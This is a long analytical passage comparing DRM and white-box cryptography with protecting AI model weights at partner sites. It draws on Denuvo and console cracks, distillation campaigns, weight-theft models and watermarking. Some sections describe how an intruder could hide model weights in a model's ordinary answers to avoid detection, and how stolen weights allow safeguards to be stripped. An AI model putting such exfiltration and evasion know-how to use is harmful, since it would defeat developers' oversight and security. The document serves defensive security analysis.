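The same arithmetic applies to a thief who wants money. If the weights are worth €8 million to the thief on release day and the attack takes a year, they are worth €1 million by the time it succeeds, so an attack that costs €1.5 million loses money. But many attackers don't calculate this way. Leong (2026), in *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*, describes four years of work on a component of a console that first went on sale in 2000.

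### What early cracks cost game publishers

The figures in the game example come from research on Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, which is owned by the content-protection company Irdeto. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explains that Denuvo ties a game to the buyer's hardware, contacts an activation server periodically and runs some of the game's code in an obfuscated virtual machine. Until recently, crackers had to find and remove these checks game by game.

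In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated the revenue lost to such cracks. He examined 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

Volckmann compared Denuvo games with each other. Comparing them with unprotected games could have misled him, because publishers may buy Denuvo mainly for games they expect to sell well. He relied on what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked" (quoted by TweakTown), since the protection lasted anywhere from days to months. If the timing of a crack had nothing to do with how well the game was selling, a drop in revenue afterward measures the effect of the crack.

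According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week reduced a game's revenue by 20%, and a crack after six weeks reduced it by 5%. Both figures fit a loss that halves every three weeks. Slashdot gives an average loss of 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, with almost no effect after that.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

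- Volckmann had no sales figures and used Steam reviews and player counts as substitutes. A crack might change how many buyers write reviews without changing sales by the same amount.
- The timing of cracks may not have been random. Tom's Hardware counts apparently only two people cracking Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, so their choice of games could have affected the later part of the sample.
- The sample ends before the cheaper attacks of 2026, which may attract a different number of pirates.

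Denuvo also has drawbacks. Publishers reportedly pay monthly or per-activation fees, and players complain that it slows games down. Research at the Rotterdam School of Management, reported in its *Studie*, suggests that players rate Denuvo games worse than others. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after the first twelve weeks "with minimal losses". Several have done so, and some removed it around release day.

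### Denuvo from 2014 to 2026

Denuvo has alternated between long periods of resisting crackers and sudden failures. Tom's Hardware reports that crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. An improved version then held for about a year and a half, until release-day cracks became normal in 2017. More obfuscation slowed attackers again around 2018, and most protected games remained uncracked from 2020 to 2025.

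In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a bypass that runs a hypervisor beneath Windows. The hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false answers, so the game runs as if it were on a legitimate buyer's PC. Crackers no longer had to understand and remove the checks in each game. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that the wait for pirated games fell from weeks to hours. By the time Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* was published, every known Denuvo game on PC had a crack or a bypass, apart from some virtual-reality titles.

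Irdeto responded with new code and a lawsuit. In October 2026, an updated Denuvo in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* stopped the usual bypass. DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe* reports that about 60 games benefited. But GSMinfo's *Microsoft готує новий захист Windows 11* (2026) reports that an improved bypass appeared by the end of the month and a full crack of *Galactic Racer* followed in November. Another new release, *Phantom Blade Zero*, was cracked in less than a month, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

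The lawsuit, filed in September, targets an anonymous cracker known as voices38 and lists 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* says that DenuvOwO, a group that released dozens of bypasses, disbanded and reportedly cited the case as a concern. Subpoenas to three online platforms did not reveal who voices38 was. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38'* reports that someone deleted one of the Steam accounts linked to voices38 on the day the court approved the subpoenas.

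Windows may soon make the bypass harder to use. GSMinfo reports that Microsoft plans to launch a feature in 2027 that lets a program check whether the PC's main security settings are on. The bypass usually requires users to turn some of them off, so a developer could keep a game from starting when those settings are off. Irdeto has not announced that it will use the feature, and the feature's value would depend on whether a hypervisor can fake the result too.

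### First break, public tool and mass use

How long a secret lasted depends on which event counts as the end. The first known break shows that an attack is possible. A public tool lets other people repeat the attack, and mass use begins when ordinary customers find it worth the effort.

These events can be far apart. Almost 22 months passed between Buchanan's announcement that he had broken Widevine L3 in Chrome and Hadad's release of a working browser extension. Xbox 360 attackers had a hardware method for years before a lasting software-only modification appeared in October 2026 (Rob, 2026, *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*).

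A hypervisor bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared about an hour after the game's release in 2026. Anyone could download it, but had to switch off important Windows protections to use it. Less than two months later, voices38 released a version without Denuvo (Maruccia, 2026, *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*). The game sold five million copies in its first five days, while the bypass was available. Nobody knows how many it would have sold without the bypass, so these sales don't show that the bypass was harmless.

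Console owners usually have to modify their own machines. In October 2026, *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* (Connor, 2026) reported a tool for PlayStation 5 system software from version 7.00 to 13.60. But Barr (2026) argues in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* that the vast majority of players lack the time or patience to use such tools. A film needs only one skilled attacker, who can share the decrypted copy with everyone else. An attacker need not publish model weights at all, since a competitor or a state can use them privately. The date of the first break therefore matters most to a model developer, but it is also the date least likely to become public.

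The table uses the first public break unless it states otherwise.

| Protection | Start | End | Time | Who was trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | First DVDs on sale in the United States, early 1997 | Release of DeCSS, October 1999 | About 2½ years | Hobbyists |
| White-box AES | Publication of the design, 2002 | Presentation of the key-extraction attack, 2004 | 2 years | Academic cryptographers |
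| AACS | First discs, April 2006 | Publication of a processing key, February 2007 | 10 months | Members of a public forum |
| Denuvo, first version | Launch, 2014 | First crack | About a month | Game pirates |
| Private keys under IEEE 1735 | Publication of the standard, 2015 | Publication of the researchers' results, 2021 | About 6 years | A team of academic researchers |
| Longest-lasting WhibOx AES entry | Submission, 2019 | Key extraction after the contest | 51 days | Contest participants |
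| Denuvo in *Resident Evil Requiem* | Release, 2026 | First bypass | About an hour | Game pirates |
| Same game | Release, 2026 | Removal of Denuvo | Less than 2 months | One known cracker |
| Xbox One | Launch, 2013 | Public hardware attack, early 2026 | About 12 years | Console hackers, and finally one security researcher |

These are elapsed times, and they don't measure how strong the protection was. The private keys under IEEE 1735 stayed out of the public record for about six years, but Speith and colleagues took between an hour and two weeks per tool to extract them. The white-box AES design lasted two years, mostly because someone had to invent the attack, which later attackers could run in minutes.

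### Whether everything gets broken

People publish successful attacks on DRM and rarely publish failed attempts, so the published record would look much the same even if many protections had survived. It is therefore weak evidence for the claim, common among DRM critics, that attackers eventually break everything.

Suppose 100 products use some form of protection. Attackers try to break 20 of them, succeed with 15 and publish only the successes. A reader of those publications would see a break rate of 100%, but the rate among the products attacked was 75%. There is no evidence about the other 80, some of which may be weak products that nobody thought worth attacking.

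Private breaks make secrets appear to have lasted longer than they did. SlySoft, for example, kept its method of decrypting AACS discs secret. A product with no published break may be strong, unattractive to attackers, or secretly broken.

Repeated survivals are also weaker evidence of strong protection than their number suggests, because products that share a design can fail together. Before December 2025, dozens of Denuvo games remained uncracked. They shared a design, and one technique then opened nearly all of them within months, including games that had resisted for a long time. The number of uncracked games had given no indication that such a class break was coming.

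The WhibOx contests avoid part of this problem because the organisers recorded every entry, broken or not. Attackers eventually broke all 265. Although many of those entries were weak, this evidence largely supports the critics' claim for software that attackers can download and run freely. The evidence is less one-sided for purpose-built hardware.

### Why the Xbox One lasted twelve years

The Xbox One is the strongest counterexample because people did try to break it. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) refers to many failed attempts over more than a decade. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public hardware-level break in early 2026.

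The abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026) credits replaceable layers with much of the console's resistance to attack. Microsoft signed and protected the games' environment, the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware separately. It also changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. AACS similarly issued new media key blocks, but the new keys kept leaking from players' memory.

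The boot ROM, a small program that is built permanently into the chip and checks everything loaded after it, was the one critical part Microsoft could not replace. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the boot ROM's executable code at about 19 kilobytes. Microsoft assumed the owner would attack it physically, so it closed the debugging connections and added random delays to make precise interference difficult.

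Gaasedelen briefly lowered the chip's voltage at two moments during start-up. The first disturbance made the processor skip the step that isolates its memory, and the second made it run his data as a program. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both succeeded together in roughly

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing had taken up to millions of restarts.

*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a report that hackers can access the Xbox One's security processor and decrypt its games and firmware. Microsoft can't fix the flaw they exploit with an update because the boot ROM is part of the chip. But the attack works only on early hardware, and TweakTown considers it impractical for widespread use. By 2026 the console was more than twelve years old, and the protection had lasted through the years when most of its games were new.

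Low demand may explain part of this record. TweakTown notes that many players preferred the rival PlayStation 4, which made the Xbox One a less attractive target. Motive matters on the PlayStation 5 too, where Barr links the recent surge of work to Sony's plan to stop producing discs for new games by 2028. Nobody can separate the effect of Microsoft's design from that of weaker demand, but the number of restarts Gaasedelen needed shows that the design made a difference.

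### Pay-TV cards and what the long-lived systems shared

People also cite later pay-TV smartcards as examples of protection that lasted. A smartcard keeps the subscriber's root key in a chip and gives the receiver a new content key every few seconds. If pirates break a card, the broadcaster can send subscribers a different card.

Pirates often found it easier to share a card than to extract its root key. In card sharing, one genuine card decrypts the content keys as they arrive, and a server passes them on to many other receivers. This is the hardware equivalent of code lifting, where an attacker uses a white-box program as it is instead of extracting its key. The broadcaster can lose subscribers even if nobody ever extracts the card's root key, so the time a card survives, taken alone, overstates the value of its protection.

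The Xbox One and these cards both kept their most important secrets in hardware their vendors had chosen for the purpose. The vendors expected breaks and could replace much of the system afterwards, by updating the console or issuing new pay-TV cards. Both designs treated the owner as a physical attacker. Intel and AMD place physical interposer attacks outside the threat model for their server TEEs, so the Xbox One's twelve years are a poor guide to how long those TEEs would protect weights from a partner with access to the machine.

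## Where the comparison between media keys and model weights fails

Most of the history of DRM and white-box cryptography concerns keys that unlock films, games or chip designs. Model weights are more like the film than the key, because they are the content the attacker wants and need no key once decrypted. But a model differs from a film in what the customer has to receive, how large the secret is, how many customers get it, how often a processor has to read it, and what a thief can do with a copy. Some of these differences favour the developer and others the thief.

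### A film has to reach the screen, but weights can stay in the chip

A viewer has to see and hear a film, so every protection system has to release the plaintext somewhere. DReaMcatcher exploited this by copying audio after the DRM had decrypted it. A model developer could have an advantage over film studios, because customers need only the model's answers and the weights can in principle stay inside the chip while the model runs.

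The answers still leave the chip, and an attacker can train another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. It is the nearest counterpart to recording a film from the screen, but a recording reproduces the whole film almost exactly, while distillation produces a different model that has learned only from the answers to the attacker's questions.

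Recovering the actual weights from a model's answers is much harder. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study that recovered the weights of a simple classifier and a 2024 study that recovered those of a language model's last layer. It adds that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals.

### How much a copy recovers

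*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a test with the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. They compared it with a copy trained only on questions and answers.

| Test | Before training | Questions and answers only | Traces from commercial models |
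|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |

The traces helped a great deal on the easy problems, but on the harder ones they improved scores by only one to five percentage points over plain answers. The gain on the easy problems may also overstate what the small model learned. Its starting score of below 1% suggests that it had trouble formatting its answers as expected, a skill it could learn from any well-written examples.

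An attacker can also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to hard problems and training favours the correct ones. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that the combination beat either method alone. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, so the stolen answers mainly give an attacker with enough computing power a head start.

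This extra training also undid much of the effect of antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's answers so that they make poor training material. The defence weakened the copy at first, but after reinforcement learning the copy almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it cut the original model's performance by 86%, which no paying customer would accept. Javaheri and colleagues found that showing users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, as commercial services do, also gave little protection against an attacker who trains further. Their budget limited tests of the combined method to models with up to three billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

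Another defence looks better, although the evidence for it is incomplete. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes letting a model reason normally and then rewriting the trace to make it less useful for training. Two student models, with four and eight billion parameters, performed worse after learning from the rewritten traces. But Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after reinforcement learning.

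### Copying on an industrial scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The newsletter Interconnects judged that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the other two companies had made much broader use of Claude.

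The September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It claims that they saved much time and money, but gives no measurement of how much capability they recovered. Some of its details are also imprecise. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had copied several models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and R1 had come out early in the year.

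China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article describes the suspected copies as slightly less capable than the leading American models but far cheaper to make. It also reports that foreign developers buy logs of other customers' conversations, which account checks can't prevent.

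A company that runs its own service can at least watch for copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits at once. The provider can then give suspects worse answers or quietly move them to a weaker model.

These defences work less well at a partner's site. The partner needs no fraudulent accounts, constant heavy use is normal there, and the developer may not see the questions at all. A partner whose servers handle 10,000 requests an hour could generate 16 million exchanges in 67 days. Keeping the weights in the chip therefore helps the developer less than it first appears, because the partner can use these exchanges to make an imperfect copy of the model without breaking the chip's protection.

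### A terabyte against sixteen bytes

An AES content key is 16 bytes long, and attackers have published such keys in forum posts. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes

(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. An intruder who has broken into a server over the network can't safely use the whole connection, however, because a terabyte leaving a machine that normally sends text is easy to notice.

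Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who hides the weights in the model's ordinary answers and collects them through fake accounts. The theft takes

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

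The researchers assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, up to 200,000 accounts and a share of up to one tenth. They also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With those figures, the formula gives:

| What the service sends each user daily | Uncompressed | Chance of success | Compressed to 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
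| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |

Compression matters this much because a thief can compress weights far more than a normal user would. A normal user needs the compressed model to run quickly, but a thief can spend time repairing it with further training. Still, the ratio of 1/32 is optimistic because it leaves only half a bit per weight. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits it fell to 48.4%, while a model with random weights scored about 26%. A model of seven billion parameters, which had much less repair training, lost nine points even at 2.26 bits. Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress better, but for the largest model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals,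 not how well the model worked.

Slow theft also gives the defender time to respond. A developer can limit how much data a server sends, or recheck answers for hidden data before sending them, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes. That check detects hidden data but does not by itself prevent theft.

Another idea is to keep changing the weights so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. In a language model, the answers depend on the product of two blocks of weights, Q and K, and not on either block alone. The server can multiply them by matching random matrices that cancel:

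(O^−T Q)^T (O K) = Q^T O^−1 O K = Q^T K

Both blocks look different afterwards, but the model gives the same answers. Brown and colleagues found that a thief can use the product of the two blocks, which doesn't change, to bring pieces from different days into a common form. In their test, making a single layer usable again was easy, but restoring a whole model was much harder.

These measures do little against the machine's owner. Brown and colleagues exclude a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive. A partner already has the encrypted file on its own disks and needs only the key. The researchers estimate that ordinary text can carry up to five hidden bits per word, so a 128-bit key could leave in as few as 26 words. A limit that delays a terabyte for months would still let the key out in a single answer.

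A model's size protects the developer from a remote thief as long as the thief can't get the encrypted file. Size helps even less on phones, because the models are small and every customer has the file.

### A few partners instead of billions of players

Widevine runs on billions of devices, too many to inspect, but a model developer may have only a handful of partners hosting its model. If inspecting a site costs €50,000 a year, inspecting ten costs €500,000, which is little compared with the value of a leading model. An inspector could look for an interposer between a processor and its memory, and the developer could pay for hardware that would be too expensive to put in every television. Having few sites therefore helps the developer protect weights held by partners, but not weights on phones and PCs.

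The developer can also mark each partner's copy of the weights differently, so that a leaked copy identifies its source, unlike a leaked AACS processing key, which many players shared.

One kind of mark is a watermark in the weights themselves. Suppose the developer picks 10,000 weights and raises or lowers each by 0.06 standard deviations, following a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. To look for the mark later, the developer multiplies each weight by its secret sign and takes the average. The original weights have no connection with the pattern, so they nearly cancel and leave about

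1/√10,000 = 0.01

standard deviations. The mark does not cancel and contributes 0.06, six times as much. Someone without the pattern sees only slightly altered numbers.

Brown and colleagues used this principle to hide 128 bits, enough to record when and where a copy originated. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on one GPU. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) and still recovered every bit. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they marked only one layer and a serious thief might train for much longer. The repair training in their compression experiments used 50 million to a billion tokens.

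The other common kind of mark is a fingerprint, a secret question to which the developer has trained the model to give a particular answer. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, found that a model of about seven billion parameters could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. About half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. If a partner runs a share α of its requests without permission and the developer slips n secret questions among them, the chance of catching the partner is

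1 − (1 − α)^n

With α at 5% and 50 working fingerprints, the chance is 92%. If fine-tuning erases half of the fingerprints, the chance falls to 72%. The developer can compensate by asking more questions.

The main experiments in both papers test fine-tuning, not quantization, but a calculation suggests that a watermark would survive moderate quantization. With four bits per weight, the typical rounding error is about 0.11 standard deviations, larger than the mark's 0.06. Because the errors barely correlate with the secret pattern, averaging over 10,000 weights reduces them to about 0.001. No similar argument applies to fingerprints, which depend on the model's behaviour, and both methods still need to be tested under quantization.

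Deliberate removal of the marks is a greater concern, and Brown and colleagues did not test it. Two partners who compared their copies would see differences only in the marked weights, and could then alter those weights. A single thief could reorder the model's internal units, which would move the marks without changing the model's answers. The developer would then have to use the original weights to restore the order before looking for the pattern.

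A mark also helps only if the developer can get access to the stolen model. When the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved users, leaked online in 2023, a different mark in each user's copy could have identified the source. The developer must be able to query the model to check a fingerprint, or have the file itself to check a watermark. A state that runs stolen weights in secret allows neither, so marking deters partners and their employees more than it deters spies.

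### A key is needed once, but weights are needed for every word

A film player can use white-box AES, even though its code is slow and bulky, because it has to decrypt only a few short keys. A language model reads its weights again for each token it produces, so decrypting them this way on every read would slow down every token.

Suppose a designer used an encoded lookup table in place of each multiplication by a weight. A one-byte input has 256 possible values, and each result takes two bytes, so the table needs 512 bytes to hide a one-byte weight. A one-terabyte model would grow to 512 terabytes, before counting the tables for adding the results together. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces computation but not storage.

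Homomorphic encryption is also slow. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary computation, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days.

This difference puts the developer at a disadvantage. White-box code can protect the key that decrypts a model, but in practice it can't protect the weights once the model is running.

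### Tying weights to particular hardware

Some researchers have looked for a form of protection that needs less computation, in which the weights themselves work only on approved machines. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of lock.

A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other hardware. Chips differ in the number formats they support and in whether they can skip weights that are zero. The developer fine-tunes the model to minimise

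L(authorised) + λ(ε − L(unauthorised))²

where L is the model's error in each format. The first term keeps the error low in the approved format. The second pushes the error in the other format towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how much this matters. In one test, an image classifier kept 93% accuracy in its approved form and fell to about 10% in the other, which is no better than guessing. The method failed between two similar eight-bit formats, where it damaged the approved version badly and barely locked the other.

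A thief can get around a soft lock by imitating the approved format in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, so the thief would need about twice as many machines. Retraining removed some locks within about five rounds, and in some cases adding random noise to the weights was enough. The lock does have an advantage over encryption because it stays in the weights after someone copies them from memory.

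A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the hardware, such as the exact number of clock cycles a chip takes for a series of additions. The machine unscrambles the weights when it loads them, so the lock does not slow the model down afterwards. But the clock measurement gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys. At 1.3 seconds per guess for the small test model, one processor could try them all in 16 days. A thief could skip the search by buying the same kind of graphics card. A stronger version uses the random state of a chip's memory at start-up, which can differ between devices and gives more than 256 bits. However, Clifford and colleagues say in a 2025 poster that the necessary firmware support is missing.

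Clifford and colleagues designed both locks against someone who has the weights but not the approved hardware. Their threat model excludes an attacker with physical access to that hardware, and they state that the locks do not provide security on their own. A partner or a phone's owner has that access, and may be able to read the unscrambled weights from memory after a hard-locked model has loaded.

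Earlier schemes had similar weaknesses. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a review posted on an online forum, describes four, all tested on small image classifiers. One decrypted the weights during use and more than doubled prediction time. Another altered only 23 to 48 weights to cut accuracy by over 80%, but a thief with some of the training data could reverse the damage by fine-tuning. A reader asked how any of the four improved on simply encrypting the file.

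### Asking permission for every answer

OML, a more ambitious proposal by Cheng and colleagues, aims to let developers hand out models that anyone can run but that answer well only with the owner's permission. The user sends the owner a short code derived from the question and gets back a token valid only for that question.

If the program only checks the token before it runs the model, an attacker who has the program can delete the check. To prevent this, the check would have to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it destroys the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would make this possible, but it still takes too much computation to be practical. Ordinary obfuscation takes very little computation but has no proof of security.

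They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers. Every permitted answer helps an attacker train a copy. Under idealised conditions, an attacker can learn the model to within an average error ε after about

N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where d measures the model's complexity, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The formula gives no usable limit for a large language model, because nobody knows suitable values for d and C, but it does show why the owner would have to cap the number of permissions.

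OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, does not block unauthorised use. It relies on fingerprints and on a deposit that the partner loses if the owner catches it cheating. This can deter a company that wants to keep its deposit and reputation, but not a thief who never signed an agreement.

### What a thief can do with stolen weights

A leaked film costs its owner sales but stays the same film, whereas a thief who has a model's weights can run the model without limits, train it for new purposes and remove its safeguards. Altering a model takes much less effort than building one. Brown and colleagues repaired their compressed model with a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the seven trillion used to train the original.

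Access controls on the developer's service do not apply to a copy on someone else's machine. Anthropic argues that even models trained on its models' answers are unlikely to keep those models' safeguards, and that foreign governments could use them in military and surveillance systems. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is stronger for stolen weights because they keep all of the model's abilities. Stolen weights can also help a thief attack the original service. The researchers who examined Google's SafetyCore used its weights to calculate images that the model misclassified, and a thief could search for ways around a language model's safeguards the same way.

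All this makes a leading model worth more to a hostile state than any film, so its developer may face attackers that no studio has had to plan for. Once the weights are stolen, nobody can recall the copies, as with a pirated film.

The main point on the other side is that models become outdated quickly. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, DeepSeek's early targets included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, while by mid-2026 another of the accused firms, Z.AI, was copying GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Companies trying to catch up evidently prefer the newest models, so the commercial value of stolen weights probably falls within a year or two.

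The danger from misuse fades more slowly. A model that can help someone attack a computer network can still do so after a better one appears, until defenders fix the weaknesses it can find. The theft also matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Many leading Chinese models are already open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware. If open models stay a year behind the best closed ones, stolen weights give their holder about a year of abilities that others can't freely obtain.

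## Robustness rules and certification as a model for partner contracts

Film studios depend on players that other companies build, and encryption can't ensure that those players are built well. Licensing bodies therefore attach conditions to the keys and patents a manufacturer needs. A developer that ships model weights to a partner can likewise attach conditions to the decryption key.

### What a product may do, and how hard it must be to change

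Compliance rules set out what a product may do with content, and robustness rules set out how hard it must be to make the product break the compliance rules. Microsoft's *Compliance & Robustness Rules* requires every finished PlayReady product to satisfy both.

If a studio marks a film "copy never", a compliance rule forbids a recorder from copying it, and a robustness rule requires the manufacturer to build the recorder so that its owner can't easily switch that restriction off. In a contract for model weights, a ban on fine-tuning would be a compliance rule, and a requirement that the server prevent its administrators from reading the weights would be a robustness rule. A partner could obey every compliance rule and still lose the weights to a thief because its servers were poorly secured.

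AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) contains most of the usual clauses. Manufacturers sign it to obtain device keys for AACS, the system that protects Blu-ray discs. Disney, Warner Bros., Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic and Sony were among the founders of AACS LA, the licensing body, so the terms had to suit both studios and manufacturers.

### Which secrets need protection, and from which tools

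The AACS licence lists the values a product must keep secret, including device keys, media keys, title keys and several private keys, along with any intermediate values derived from them. It separately lists values that may be public but must not be altered, such as AACS LA's public keys and the revocation lists stored in a player.

The licence then states how well a product must resist different classes of tools. Microsoft's guide for developers of PlayReady SL3000 products takes the same approach but sets a higher standard for device secrets and content keys:

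| Tools | Examples from the AACS licence | AACS | SL3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely available | Screwdrivers, clips, soldering irons | Must fail | Must fail |
| Specialised | Debuggers, decompilers, memory-chip readers | Must fail | Must fail |
| Professional software | No separate class | May succeed, but only with difficulty | Must fail |
| Professional hardware | Logic analysers, chip disassembly systems | May succeed, but only with difficulty | May succeed, but only with difficulty |

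Several requirements in both documents measure difficulty by what a "typical consumer" could do with the tools. A data centre technician at a partner firm is far more capable than a typical consumer. Tools also get cheaper over time, as the interposer attacks on server TEEs showed.

The AACS licence does not require products to resist "circumvention devices", meaning tools made specifically to defeat AACS. The exception probably keeps manufacturers from being in breach as soon as someone sells a cracking program. In a contract for model weights, the same exception would exclude the most likely threat, because a serious attacker would build a tool specifically to defeat the protection.

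Other rules are vaguer. DTCP protects films sent between devices in a home. Its licensing body, DTLA, released a stronger version, DTCP2, in June 2017 for formats such as 4K. A clause reprinted by Law Insider, a contract database, requires DTCP2 products to be "clearly designed to effectively frustrate attempts" to defeat their protection. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether a product meets that standard.

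MovieLabs, a technology company owned by the major studios, publishes a specification for protecting high-value films, but each studio decides independently whether to require it. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that meeting the specification will satisfy every studio.

### Who tests the product

Under the AACS licence, testing becomes mandatory only after AACS LA announces that an approved test body is available. Manufacturers may then sell a new player only if it has passed. The tests must be objective and reproducible, with a clear pass or fail result, and the accompanying questionnaire allows only "yes" or "no" answers.

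This format suits compliance rules better than robustness rules. A tester can quickly check whether a recorder blocks copying of a marked disc, but whether a professional could extract a key "only with difficulty" depends on who tries and for how long.

A manufacturer that has passed a test with an approved body may run the same test itself on later products. It may also apply to become an approved body and certify its own products, subject to audits by AACS LA.

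Official testing brings a legal benefit called a safe harbour. Neither AACS LA nor a studio can claim damages or block sales over the aspects of a product that passed. A manufacturer that tests its own product without being an approved body does not get this protection. CDSA's *Riscure Covers PlayReady SL3000 Security Assessments* (2022) reported that the security firm Riscure also used liability to promote outside testing of SL3000 products. Riscure has a commercial interest in such assessments, but the argument is reasonable. The drawback of a safe harbour is that the studios bear the loss if the official test misses a flaw.

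DTCP relies on checklists that manufacturers fill in themselves. Law Insider's *Common use of Robustness Checklist Clause in Contracts* shows that DTLA only "strongly recommends" the checklist for the original DTCP. For DTCP2, manufacturers must complete one for each implementation, according to a clause on Law Insider.

### How a product qualifies for SL3000

Microsoft introduced SL3000 in April 2015 to help manufacturers get studios' permission to play 4K films and other premium releases. This level is only for devices that protect their secrets with a TEE, while the lower level, SL2000, also covers software applications.

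The process distinguishes intermediate products, such as a chip with its TEE software, from the final products that consumers buy, such as a television that contains the chip.

1. The chip maker signs two agreements with Microsoft and receives PlayReady's source code. According to Microsoft's *Developing with PlayReady*, it may pass the source code only to other companies licensed to make intermediate products.
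2. The chip maker must have the hardware and firmware reviewed against the SL3000 requirements. It can hire an outside test house or do the review itself.
3. It documents the results and gives them to the companies that build televisions with the chip.
4. The television manufacturer tests the finished product itself. It may ship the television with an SL3000 certificate if the chip conforms and the whole product meets the rules. It does not need an outside test house and does not have to show its tests to anyone.

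Under Microsoft's guide, any maker of an intermediate product may choose self-review, regardless of the company's experience or the product's complexity, provided it documents the review.

According to the guide, the most demanding requirements concern the chip and its TEE, which a television manufacturer may be unable to examine. Reviewing the chip separately also saves work, because one review can replace 50 if 50 television models use the same chip. But a mistake by the chip maker would affect all 50 models, and possibly nobody outside the company has checked its work.

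Microsoft's checklist for intermediate products has 51 entries:

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content accessibility | 5 | Decrypted content stays inside the TEE |
| Content protection robustness | 8 | Software outside the TEE can't reveal content keys |
| Porting kit robustness | 4 | Common tools can't alter the stored record of the last valid time |
| TEE robustness | 18 | An update can't return the device to a less secure version |
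| TEE compliance | 16 | Each device has its own symmetric key |

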